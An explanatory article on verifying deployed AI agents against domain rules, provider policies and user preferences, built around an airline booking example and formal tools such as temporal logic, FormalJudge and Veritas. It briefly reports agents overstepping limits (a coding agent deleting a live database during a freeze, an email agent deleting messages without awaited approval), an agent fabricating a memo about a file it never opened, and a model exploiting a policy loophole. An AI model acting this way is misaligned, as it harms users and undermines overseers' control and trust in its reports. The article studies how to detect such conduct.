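# Verifying the behaviour of deployed AI agents when tasks and preferences differ by domain

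## What does it mean to verify a deployed AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that works on a task over several steps by calling tools that change something outside it, such as a booking, a bank balance or a row in a database. Verifying a deployed agent means deciding whether its behaviour in real use met some standard. The verifier is the person, program, organisation or other model that makes that decision.

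The question has become practical because companies and private users now give agents access to live systems. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). TechBriefly (2026) reported that in February 2026 an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval.

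Developers still rely mainly on people to check deployed agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers between July and October 2025 about how they evaluate agents already in service or on trial. Of the 31 who answered that question, 74% used human review, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% applied fixed rules (they could name several methods). The sample is small, leans towards the researchers' professional networks and is now a year old, so the exact shares matter less than the explanation from the interviews, which is that most agents produce no quick signal of whether they are right. Developers can quickly check whether code compiles, but a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may surface only as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

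### An agent at an airline

One example of a deployed agent is an assistant that changes and cancels bookings for an airline's customers. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, gave researchers a standard version of this assistant by including an airline as one of its two domains. *τ²-Bench* (2025) revised the tasks and printed the whole policy document that the agent must follow. In this example, the customer is the user, the party the agent acts for, and the airline is the provider, the party that builds or operates the agent.

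The agent's language model can only produce text. When it writes a tool call, which is a tool's name and some arguments, the software around the model, called the harness, passes the call to the airline's reservation system and brings back the result. The model then writes its next message or call. The harness also asks for permissions and keeps the records. The airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has fourteen tools for acting on the airline's systems, including one for booking, one for cancelling and one for handing the customer over to a human. The trace is the ordered record of a single run, with its tool calls, arguments, results and approvals.

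Suppose that on 15 May a customer writes that she cannot fly on the 29th after all, because her plans have changed, and asks for her money back. The trace might look like this:

| Line | Recorded event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_user_details`, with her user id | regular member, one credit card on file |
| 2 | `get_reservation_details`, with the reservation number | basic economy, booked 12 May, no travel insurance |
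| 3 | `get_flight_status`, with flight number and date | available |
| 4 | request for approval: cancel, refund to the card | customer answers yes |
| 5 | `cancel_reservation`, with the reservation number | cancelled |

A successful tool call is not evidence that the agent was allowed to make it. Suppose an airline's AI agent cancels a ticket with the customer's agreement, and the refund is on its way. The airline's policy allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers her reason. None of these conditions holds, but the reservation system accepts the call because it doesn't check them. The policy document warns the agent about this gap twice, once for flight changes and once for cancellations, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026)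 uses the gap as a ready-made test for software that blocks forbidden calls.

### Three standards for the same conduct

Every step of such a run falls under the rules and laws of the domain, the provider's policies and the user's preferences.

The domain's rules include the law as well as fare conditions like the ones above. In the United States, eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, a section of the federal regulations, requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within that time without penalty, for bookings made at least a week before departure. More general law also applies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation after an airline's chatbot wrongly suggested to a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 (Thompson,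 *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024). An agent can not only give the same wrong advice as that chatbot but also act on it.

Provider policies govern how the agent works. The benchmark's airline requires the agent to list the details of any change and get the customer's explicit yes before updating the database, to make one tool call at a time, and to offer no compensation unless the customer asks. The benchmark puts these instructions and the fare conditions in one document, but they have different origins, and an airline can change its instructions far more freely than it can change the law.

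The user's preferences are the hardest of the three to determine. One simulated customer in *τ²-Bench* wants a particular flight for herself and a companion, will pay up to $500, will drop the companion only if the price is higher, and will pay only with a travel certificate. The simulated customers reveal these preferences gradually, as the agent asks. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) addresses the same difficulty using the law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. He asks whether any platform will do, which unstated limits apply, and when the agent has to come back for consent, none of which the instruction specifies.

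The standards can also conflict. The airline's policy requires the agent to obtain the reason for a cancellation, but a customer with a medical reason may prefer to keep it private. Policy can also conflict with law. The policy allows the agent to offer a certificate as a gesture to some customers who complain about a cancelled flight, but it forbids the agent to pass on information that came from neither the user nor the tools. The federal regulation requires an airline that offers a voucher in place of a refund to disclose that the customer is entitled to the refund. An agent that offered the certificate in place of a refund and read the ban strictly would leave out this disclosure, so following the airline's instructions would put the airline in breach of the regulation.

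Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a subtler conflict in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Simulated customers wanted to change basic economy flights, which the airline forbids. The same policy lets any passenger change cabin, and lets passengers outside basic economy change flights, so the model upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flight. This served the customer and followed the letter of the rules, but the benchmark counted it as a failure because only a refusal was marked correct. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted by dave-engineer (2025), called the manoeuvre "insightful (and legitimate)", but the system card describes it as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions and advises against using the airline tasks to measure adherence to policy. When Anthropic corrected the tasks and their grading, the same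 model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. The model had not changed, so the whole rise came from the corrections, only some of which concerned the loopholes.

The law takes priority over an airline's instructions, but there is no equally clear ranking between a customer's wish and the spirit of a fare rule. Someone has to decide which matters more before a verifier can judge such a case.

### Met, violated or undetermined

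A policy is a rule, stated in ordinary language, that the agent must follow. A specification is a policy or task goal written precisely enough for a procedure to check. Turning a policy into a specification takes work of its own.

Let T be the trace, φ the specification, and P the set of admissible preferences, which are all the preferences the user might have, given what she has said and done so far. No trace records everything, so let H(T) be the set of all courses of events that would have left exactly this record. For any one course of events h and any one preference p, φ(h, p) is either true or false. An ideal verifier V(T, φ, P) then returns:

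- "met" if φ(h, p) is true for every h in H(T) and every p in P;
- "violated" if φ(h, p) is false for every h in H(T) and every p in P;
- "undetermined" in all other cases.

The verdict on the trace above is "violated", because the record rules out each of the four grounds for cancellation and no preference the customer might have would supply one. If line 3 were deleted, the verdict would be "undetermined", because the remaining record would be compatible with the airline having already cancelled the flight, in which case the agent acted properly. If the customer had booked on the evening of 14 May, the verdict would be "met".

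Preferences can leave a case undetermined in the same way. Suppose her first message had said only that she couldn't make the 29th and asked the agent to sort it out. Some admissible preferences would then favour a new date over a refund, so her wishes would leave it undetermined whether the agent should cancel without further questions. Her yes on line 4 removes those preferences from P. How much an agent should ask, and what a verifier can do when the user won't answer, is a large subject.

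Some verifiers cannot return "uncertain". *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers deposit money that goes to the user when a trace proves a broken promise. Its checks return only "satisfied" or "violated", which is enough because they cover only rules that a recorded trace can settle. The model that graded answers in Anthropic's document-search tests could also return "uncertain". Without that option, a verifier has to give doubtful cases one of the other two verdicts, and nobody can then tell them apart from the clear ones. In the cases that Pan and colleagues studied, teams that used a model as a judge sent its low-confidence verdicts to human experts and spot-checked a share of the confident ones.

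### Policies that need interpretation, and two kinds of error

The formal statement assumes that φ has a definite answer once the facts are known. Hua and colleagues call a policy objective when a formal rule can decide it, such as a ban on sending money to one numbered account. They call it subjective when it requires interpretation, such as a ban on sending money to people the user doesn't like. At the airline, whether the customer booked within 24 hours is objective. The instruction to give no subjective recommendations is subjective, because two careful readers could disagree about whether "the morning flight has the shorter connection" is a recommendation or a fact.

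Even under the same policy, the boundary depends partly on the harness. If the harness records approval as a separate event tied to a particular call, as on line 4, a simple program can check that the customer said yes. If her consent appears only in the conversation ("fine, I suppose, whatever's easiest"), someone has to interpret it.

Real verifiers also make mistakes. A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes behaviour that broke the standard, and raises a false alarm when it faults behaviour that met the standard. At the airline, a false acceptance lets an improper refund through, and a false alarm stops a customer from cancelling a ticket she was entitled to cancel. Researchers have no settled names for these errors. Hua and colleagues count false alarms as "false positives", because for them a positive is a detected violation. Anthropic calls correct answers that a grader marked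 wrong "false negatives", because there a positive is a correct answer. Both terms describe the same error, so a reader who compares published rates has to check what each author counts as a positive.

The Anthropic case also shows how a verifier's errors can be mistaken for an agent's. After a new grading prompt reduced the number of correct answers marked wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 72.89% on the same transcripts, up from 70.12%.

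### When the verifier looks, at what, and from where

For most software, much of the verification can happen before release. Agents are different because, as Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A conventional program that maintains a computer cluster applies corrections that a developer wrote in advance, whereas an agent decides what to do during the run, based on its goal, its observations and its tools. Tests before release therefore cover only a sample of its possible behaviour, and its behaviour in use may differ from that sample. Yue's email agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox before she connected it to her real one. In a survey described in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half of 157 enterprises had shipped an agent that passed their internal evaluations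 and then failed a customer. The respondents selected themselves, so the share among all firms could be quite different. Verification during use examines actual runs, either by checking each action before it takes effect or by reviewing the trace afterwards.

A verifier must also look at how the agent reached its result. Many checks compare only the result with the desired one, for example by inspecting the reservation database after the run. If the airline agent had skipped line 4 and cancelled without asking, the database would look exactly the same. *τ²-Bench* also checks what the agent told the customer and whether it took certain required actions. Hua and colleagues, working with a successor of that benchmark, still found that such checks do not establish compliance with every policy, and they made new annotations for 388 runs from two benchmarks to get compliance labels. An agent can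 also behave well without giving the customer what they asked for, as when it properly refuses a forbidden cancellation.

Verification also depends on who controls the system. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes verifying a system one controls from verifying a system somebody else controls. In the first case, the verifier can question the system freely, with questions such as "What were you doing last night?" In the second, another party runs the system and signals that it has certain properties, and the verifier must decide whether to believe the signal. The second case has all the technical difficulties of the first, plus problems of trust and incomplete information.

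The airline holds its own agent's traces, can change the harness to record more, and can rerun a doubtful case. The customer has less access, and any complaint she makes may rest on logs held by the airline. US regulators' access falls between the two. The rule on customer service plans requires each airline to audit its own adherence once a year and keep the results available to the Department of Transportation for two years, so the department can review the airline's self-audit.

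Trager wants outside verification because of competition. If a new technique makes systems safer at every level of performance, rival developers may use the gain to increase performance and end up no safer than before. They have less reason to do this if each can confirm that the others are also holding back, which requires evidence about systems they do not run.

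## How are a domain's rules turned into checks?

The definition of an ideal verifier assumes that a specification already exists. An airline usually has only a policy document in ordinary English, which somebody has to turn into checks that a program can apply to a trace.

Turning a domain's rules into checks takes roughly four steps. Someone splits the document into single requirements, works out which recorded events bear on each one, writes each requirement in a formal language, and connects the result to a program that reads the trace. The choice of events matters a good deal. *PolicyGuard* (2026) splits the benchmark airline's 167-line policy by hand into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them (67.4%) depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A check that sees only a tool call and its arguments cannot determine whether the agent met these requirements. For example, a call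 to `cancel_reservation` includes the reservation number, but not whether the customer agreed or what kind of ticket she bought.

### One cancellation rule in temporal logic

In the rule "cancel only after the customer confirms, and only if the fare allows it", the condition about confirmation has to be interpreted before it can be formalised. The policy requires an explicit yes before any database update, and *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) quotes its bracketed list of updates: booking, modifying flights, editing baggage, upgrading the cabin and updating passenger information. Cancelling is not on the list, but the list is more naturally read as a set of examples, since a cancellation plainly changes the database. The formula below therefore requires confirmation, although a literal reader could treat the list as complete and let the agent cancel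 without asking.

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, define it over infinite sequences, which suits a machine controller that never stops. An agent's run does stop, so Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, use a version for finite traces. The cancellation rule needs three basic statements, each of which is true or false at every line of the trace:

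- `cancel`: the agent calls `cancel_reservation` at this line;
- `yes`: at this line the customer agrees to the cancellation, having seen its details;
- `fare_ok`: at this line at least one of the airline's four grounds for cancelling holds, such as a booking less than 24 hours old.

The rule then becomes

`φ = ((¬cancel U yes) ∨ □¬cancel) ∧ □(cancel → fare_ok)`

The symbols have these meanings:

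- ¬a is "not a", a ∧ b is "a and b", and a ∨ b is "a or b, or both".
- a → b is "if a, then b". It is false only at a line where a is true and b is false.
- □a is "always a". It is true at a line if a is true there and at every later line.
- a U b is "a until b". It is true at a line if b is true there or at some later line, and a is true at every line before that.

A trace satisfies φ if φ is true at line 1. "Later" extends only to the trace's last line, so anything that φ requires to happen must happen by then. The logic also has symbols for "at the next line" (○) and "eventually" (◇), but this rule uses neither.

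Here is the airline trace from the previous section, with two possible booking dates. The request reaches the agent on the afternoon of 15 May.

| Line | Recorded event | `cancel` | `yes` | `fare_ok`, booked evening of 14 May | `fare_ok`, booked 12 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | three lookups | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | customer answers yes | false | true | true | false |
| 5 | `cancel_reservation` | true | false | true | false |

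With the booking of 14 May, the trace passes. `yes` is true at line 4 and `cancel` is false at every earlier line, so `¬cancel U yes` is true. `cancel` is true only at line 5, where `fare_ok` is also true, so `□(cancel → fare_ok)` is true. With the booking of 12 May, `¬cancel U yes` is still true, but at line 5 `cancel` is true and `fare_ok` is false. The implication is false at that line, so `□(cancel → fare_ok)` is false, and therefore φ is false.

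The remaining piece, `□¬cancel`, covers runs with no cancellation. Without it, an agent that rightly refused to cancel would fail the check whenever the customer never said yes.

The formula misses at least two kinds of error. If a customer with two reservations agrees to cancel one and the agent cancels both, φ is still true as long as both fares allow cancellation, because a single `yes` covers every later cancellation. φ is also true if she says yes and then "wait, no" before the agent makes the call. Tying each approval to a reservation number fixes the first problem, but this requires first-order logic, which can refer to particular objects as well as to true and false statements. *Soteria* (2026) includes 24 specifications for this airline in that form, with conditions that require the identifiers in different calls to match.

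*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* checked each call that would change the airline's database against rules of this kind before the call ran. The checks blocked 33 calls, 14 of which were ineligible cancellations. These counts don't show whether blocking calls leads to tasks being done properly.

### Direct translation by a language model

Few airline staff can write temporal logic, so they might ask a language model to write the formula, though early results with this kind of translation were discouraging. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested translation from English into PDDL, the standard formal language for planning tasks. A PDDL task has one file that lists the possible actions and another that gives the starting state and the goal. The models had to write the second file from an English description. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1%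 had valid syntax and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Gemma 2 27B, the best of the models given extra training for the task, reached 34.2%.

The test of meaning is stricter than a test of whether the file works, but it allows different wordings. Many files can describe the same task, so the researchers' program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts. It adds the facts that must hold in every reachable goal state, then looks for a one-to-one match between the objects in the two graphs. A model fails if it writes a solvable problem about the wrong tower of blocks. Some failures were less serious. The models often added object types that the given domain did not use, and scores rose a lot when the researchers ignored this.

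Newer models now get most of these problems right. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 60 Planetarium problems per run, with feedback and up to two chances to repair a draft. GPT-5.5 got the meaning right in 93.2% of cases, or 98.3% when it also saw a worked example. Claude Opus 4.7 got 96.7% right at the first attempt and all of them after repair. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, got only 26.7% right under the same conditions, so the improvement came from the models and not from an easier sample.

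It is less clear how widely this applies. On problems with quantities and durations, more than 90% of the files produced by the same two strong models passed the automatic checks, but at most a quarter matched the reference. That comparison counts some harmless differences as errors, so the true share of correct files is between those two figures. Most of the English descriptions were also already close to the formal structure. Some evidence on looser language is encouraging. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), six models translated goals that video game testers had written informally, and all scored above 92%. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and from things the formal model of the game could not express.

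Models still have more trouble with temporal logic, which suits rules about the order of an agent's actions. Bayat and colleagues generated 1,475 formulas, expressed each in English in four ways, and asked models to recover the formula. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 67.7% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 62.8%, and both did worse as formulas grew. These formulas are random and contain up to 80 symbols and statements, whereas the cancellation rule has 13. Size doesn't fully explain the errors, since the best score on an older set of 43 smaller patterns was only 76.2%. Some errors were due to the English wording. People reviewed the sentences that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, and average success rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

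An average also doesn't show how unevenly errors are spread across requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models each translated 15 requirements five times. All six got two of the requirements right every time. On the hardest requirement, average first-try success was 17%, and four of the six models failed all five attempts, so asking them again would not have helped.

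Translating a rule into a formula is difficult partly because each symbol must refer to the right thing in the actual system. *GinSign* (2025) scored these links separately from the formula's logical structure. Lang2LTL, an earlier translator, got the structure right every time, but the complete formula right in only 38.8% to 73.6% of cases, depending on the domain. At the airline, a formula could correctly require confirmation before cancellation but treat the wrong recorded event as confirmation.

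Tools that force a model to write valid formulas improve validity much more than correctness. In *LTLGuard* (2026), such a tool and some relevant examples raised a small model's share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but its share of correct formulas only from 7.1% to about 40%. The purpose-built translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced 93.7% valid formulas but only 27.8% correct ones. Passing a syntax check is therefore weak evidence that a translation is correct.

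### FormalJudge: facts from a model, verdict from a solver

A model can answer many small questions and leave the logic to a solver, instead of writing a whole formula at once. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that works this way. A model breaks the user's request into atomic facts, each of which can be checked with a short question about the trace. Ordinary code extracts the facts stored in structured records, such as prices and dates, and a model answers the remaining questions. The system then writes the conditions in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, checks whether they all hold.

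In one example, a user planning a trip to Paris has a budget of $800 and says that, if they fly, the hotel booking must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The $750 total is within the budget, but check-in is a day before arrival, so the date condition fails and the verdict is "unsafe".

The researchers compared FormalJudge with five versions of a model judge, all using Claude Opus 4.5: a plain judge, one told to reason step by step, one shown labelled examples, one given a tidied version of the trace, and one that wrote and ran Python checks. The traces came from seven agent models on three benchmarks. FormalJudge was the most accurate in every combination, with a reported average gain of 16.6% over the plain judge, though the gain varied between benchmarks. On VitaBench, which covers food delivery, shops and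 travel bookings and is the closest to the airline, it scored between 64% and 82%, 2 to 7 points above the best alternative for each agent. On a benchmark that tests whether agents invent results when their tools fail, it scored 90% to 97% and led by 15 points or more.

I̶t is not obvious that the solver deserves the credit for the larger gain.

The researchers had written fifteen questions for that benchmark in advance, along with formulas for the kinds of deception it contains, and the competing judges received neither. On the other benchmarks, the reference labels came from frontier models, including Opus 4.5, which also served as the judge, so "accuracy" there means agreement with other models rather than with people. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the steps a model performs, which are splitting the request and extracting the facts.

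### Veritas: a verifier written for each task

In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a separate verifier for each task before any other agent attempts it. The verifier is an ordinary program. For the airline and banking tasks of τ²-Bench, it receives the conversation and the database's state before and after the run, and returns a pass or fail.

Veritas adds three things to a plain coding agent. The first is an evidence header that lists what the verifier will be able to see. It gives the database priority over the conversation when both are relevant to a requirement, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. The second is a library of 19,603 rules that tasks tend to leave unstated. It covers six domains, with two sets of rules each for finance and law and one each for banking and airlines. The third is a list of nine principles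 for writing checks, such as checking outcomes rather than the specific steps taken to reach them.

The researchers compared Veritas with seven plain harnesses, all driving the same model, GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the benchmark's official verdicts by Cohen's kappa,

`κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)`

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. If two verifiers agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. A missing verdict counted as an error.

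On 58 τ²-Bench tasks, Veritas scored 0.787, against 0.726 for the best plain harness, Claude Code. This lead is too small to rely on, because each configuration ran once, two runs of plain Claude Code differed by 0.083, and the researchers had designed Veritas partly on these tasks. Adding Veritas's three mechanisms to Claude Code lowered its score to 0.688. The evidence that the mechanisms work together is better. OpenCode, the harness Veritas is built on, scored 0.563 without them. Removing the library lowered Veritas's score to 0.472, and removing the authoring principles lowered it to 0.250 because the coding agent then added checks that rejected correct work. Rejecting correct work is also the main error of the finished verifiers.

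One airline task shows how the library helps. A silver member books a basic economy ticket and asks to use her full free baggage allowance, which is one bag. The agent writing the verifier could not see the airline's policy. Without the library, Claude Code searched the database, found that no basic economy booking had any bags, and wrote a check that required zero bags. With the library, it found a rule that silver members get two free bags in economy and correctly guessed that basic economy allows one fewer.

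### Correct proofs about the wrong rule

A solver can establish that a trace satisfies the specification somebody wrote, but not that the specification matches the policy. Where the two differ, the solver can accept a trace that breaks the policy or flag one that follows it, with the same certainty as when it is correct. Dantas and colleagues use the term "false assurance" for the case where a checker working from a wrong formula finds no violation in an unsafe plan.

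In the Paris trip, for example, the user asked for a hotel stay starting on the arrival day, but the formal condition requires only that check-in is not earlier than arrival. A booking from 17 March would leave the traveller without a bed on the night of the 16th, and Z3 would correctly prove that it meets the condition.

Hand-written checks have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found 24 airline tasks in τ²-Bench whose correct solution leaves the database unchanged, typically because the agent should refuse. For 23 of them, the official check tests only whether the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

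Wrong facts make a check as unreliable as wrong rules do. In a FormalJudge case study, an agent could not open a file but wrote a memo about its contents anyway. The Dafny program that detected this combines three true-or-false values in a formula, and a model supplied those values. If the model had misread the memo as admitting the failure, the program would have proved the opposite verdict just as easily.

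False acceptances tend to be harder to notice than false alarms. A customer who cannot cancel a valid ticket will complain, but a false acceptance produces the same clean report as proper conduct, so nobody has a reason to look at it again. It is therefore worth testing specifications on traces that should fail, such as a run with the confirmation removed.

### Ways to catch a wrong translation

Bayat and colleagues turn each formula back into English using fixed grammatical rules, and a person confirms the sentence before the system uses the formula. This should catch a formula that reverses the order of two events. It might not catch a cancellation rule that fails to specify which reservation the customer agreed to cancel. That rule would come back as something like "the agent does not cancel until the customer says yes", and most people would approve it without thinking of a customer with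 two reservations. Bayat and colleagues' benchmark measures translation but not how often people notice a bad paraphrase. Dantas and colleagues conclude from earlier systems that clarifying questions reduce errors but don't eliminate them. At an airline, the person to ask is whoever owns the policy. The customer can speak only for her own wishes, which aren't in any rulebook and need other methods.

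Splitting rules into smaller parts makes them easier to translate. The survey finds that it reduces errors in temporal logic, although the figures come from older models. But someone still has to choose the parts, and FormalJudge's remaining errors come partly from that step. Splitting can also lose what the parts were meant to achieve together. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a basic economy ticket and then changed the flight, each step satisfied its own rule.

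Dantas and colleagues describe mining rules from regulations as being at an early stage. A simple script assembled the Veritas library from existing text without using a model, so this step introduced no new translation errors. But the library has many entries only where people had already written rules down in a suitable form. Airlines account for 77 of its 19,603 entries, and these come from other tasks in the same benchmark, not from aviation law.

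**Expert review** is the most direct remedy and probably the most reliable, although nobody has compared it with the others on the same policies. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted rules for the retail, airline and telecom domains of τ²-Bench in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Two of the 45 finished rules are still stricter than the written policy. The researchers separately count the calls that these two rules block, which is good practice because it avoids mistaking a known mismatch for misconduct by the agent. However, experts do not have time to review rules for every domain in which companies deploy agents.

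### What a new domain costs

The *LEANGUARD* rules for three domains take up a modest 583 lines of code and govern 43 tools, or about 15 rules and 200 lines per domain. But they cover only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. For a second benchmark with seven domains, the team reused one policy template but still needed a reviewed contract for each of 199 tools, stating which arguments the tool accepts and what it changes.

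Most of the effort goes into deciding what the policy text means and which records show whether an agent complied, and two competent teams may decide differently. *PolicyGuard* divides the airline's policy into 43 requirements, while *Soteria* has 24 specifications for the same airline. Some of the difference will come from how finely each team divided the rules, so the number of formalised rules is a poor measure of coverage. Teams also have to repeat this work, because each change to the policy or to a tool can make an old formula wrong.

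Veritas moves some of this work from people to computers. Each new benchmark needs one adapter, with four functions that package the tasks, specify what the verifier will receive, test the finished program and collect it. On τ²-Bench, the coding agent then read about 1.7 million tokens per task, most of it repeated text that the system had cached. The adapter does not supply the domain's unstated rules. Without its library, Veritas did worse on τ²-Bench than the plain harness it was built on, so a company entering a domain where nobody has collected such rules may have to write them first.

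## How can an agent be checked against preferences that are private or ambiguous?

A verifier can look up in a rulebook which tickets an airline's agent may cancel, but not which flight a particular customer wants. The verifier may lack that information because the customer hasn't decided. For instance, she may never have considered whether a refundable fare is worth the extra money. She may also have decided but not said so, or she may have a reason to hide her preference. A seller who learns the most she would pay can charge that price, and she may not want an airline to know about an illness.

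Asking the customer is usually enough to learn a preference she hasn't stated. It often fails when she hasn't decided what she prefers, because she has no answer to give. When she wants to keep a preference private, the verifier needs evidence that doesn't reveal it.

### Checking against every admissible preference

A verifier that doesn't know what the user prefers can still test the agent's behaviour against every admissible preference and return "undetermined" when the results differ.

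Suppose a customer asks an agent for "a good flight to Denver", and she could be any of three kinds of traveller. Each wants the lowest total cost, which is the ticket price, plus the hours of travel times the value she puts on an hour, minus the value she puts on a refund option if the ticket has one. The thrifty traveller values an hour at $10 and a refund option at $20. The hurried traveller values them at $60 and $20, and the traveller with uncertain plans values them at $20 and $150.

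| Flight | Price | Hours | Refundable | Total cost, thrifty | Total cost, hurried | Total cost, uncertain plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | 9 | no | **$390** | $840 | $480 |
| B | $420 | 5 | no | $470 | **$720** | $520 |
| C | $450 | 6 | yes | $490 | $790 | **$420** |
| D | $480 | 9 | no | $570 | $1,020 | $660 |

If the agent must book the traveller's best flight, booking D is a violation whichever of the three travellers she is. Flights A, B and C are each best for one of the three, so booking any of them can't be judged right or wrong without knowing which traveller she is. A verifier that ignored preferences would have to give flight A the same verdict for all three travellers, and would be wrong about at least one. If the airline also sold a refundable five-hour flight for $310, that flight would be best for all three, and the agent could book it without information about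 which one it was serving.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this idea into a rule for the agent. Let Γ(p) be the set of actions that are acceptable under preference p, and P the set of admissible preferences. The agent should act if the sets Γ(p) have at least one action in common:

`⋂ Γ(p) ≠ ∅, taken over all p in P`

If every Γ(p) is non-empty but they have no element in common, the agent should ask her what she prefers. If the request is impossible whatever she prefers, such as a refundable flight under $200 when nobody sells one, asking won't help, and the agent should propose the smallest change to her requirements that would make the request feasible.

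Real preferences vary continuously, so a verifier can't always list them in a table. Decision analysts handle this with robust ordinal regression, which considers every value function that fits the person's known choices. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) defines one option as "necessarily preferred" to another if it is at least as good under all of these functions, and "possibly preferred" if it is at least as good under at least one. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) tests for necessary preference with linear programming. The program searches for a fitting value function that ranks the other option strictly higher. If there is none, the first option is necessarily preferred.

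Someone still has to decide which preferences to include in P, and the verdict depends on that choice. Flight D seems unjustifiable unless P includes a traveller whose employer pays and who earns more loyalty points on more expensive fares. The verifier will give definite verdicts on cases it should leave open if P is too narrow, and will leave almost every case undetermined if P is too wide.

### What a question is worth

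Checking one decision can take much less information than learning what someone wants. Suppose the agent has booked flight A. The verifier can check this choice by asking the customer whether she would rather have paid $150 more for flight C. If she is the thrifty traveller, she will say no, and flight A was right. Either of the other two would say yes, which makes flight A wrong, so the verifier can judge the booking without knowing which of those two she is.

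Asking users about their preferences before the agent makes a booking is better than asking afterwards. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a critique of how agent systems handle authority, warns that outcomes heavily influence the feedback users give afterwards. For example, a traveller whose meeting was cancelled may come to believe that she had always wanted a refundable ticket.

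The value of asking in advance depends on how much a wrong guess would cost. If the three travellers are equally likely, the agent's best guess is flight C, which leaves the thrifty traveller $100 worse off than her best flight would, the hurried one $70 worse off and the third no worse off. The average loss is about $57, so a question that identifies the traveller is worth asking if she values the time and delay at less than that. Now suppose earlier bookings suggest a 90% chance that she is the thrifty traveller and a 5% chance that she is each of the others. Flight A then has an expected loss of $9. If she is in a meeting for two hours and the fare is likely to rise by $20 before she answers, asking costs more than the $9 it would save on average.

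Mistakes also do less harm when the user can reverse them. If the airline allows free cancellation within 24 hours, the agent can book flight A, tell her at once what it assumed, and let her object.

A verifier could reasonably conclude from this calculation that the agent was right not to ask, and still return "undetermined" on whether flight A met the customer's preferences. It should report the two verdicts separately.

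### Testing an agent's values with a few comparisons

A verifier could try to establish that an agent's values match the user's, and then rely on that for later decisions instead of checking each booking. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) works out when a short test can do this. It compares the test to a driving test and aims for a single test that works for any agent.

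They represent values as a reward function, which gives each situation s a score:

`R(s) = w · f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + … + w_k f_k(s)`

Here f(s) lists k features of the situation, such as price and hours, and w gives the weight of each feature. Let F(a) be the total features of a whole course of action a, with later features discounted. If the user prefers a to b, then her weights satisfy

`w · (F(a) − F(b)) > 0`

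Each comparison therefore rules out half of the space of possible weights. The region left after all the necessary comparisons is the "aligned reward polytope", a shape with flat sides. An agent whose own weights w′ lie inside it will make only choices that are optimal for the user. The test is whether every entry of Δw′ is positive, where Δ is the matrix whose rows are the differences F(a) − F(b).

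The traveller with uncertain plans makes this concrete. Measure everything in dollars, and let x be the value of an hour and y the value of a refund option. She prefers flight C to each of the others, which gives three inequalities:

- C over A: 3x + y > 150
- C over B: y − x > 30
- C over D: 3x + y > −30

The inequality for D follows from the one for A, so the test can leave it out. Linear programming finds such redundancies automatically. Two comparisons are therefore enough to verify any agent that chooses among these four flights by weighing price, time and refunds. The agent doesn't need her exact weights. An agent with x = 30 and y = 90 instead of her 20 and 150 passes both comparisons and still books flight C.

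The inequalities have to be strict. If the test required only "at least as good", an agent that gives every feature a weight of zero would pass. That agent is indifferent between all flights, so it could book flight D.

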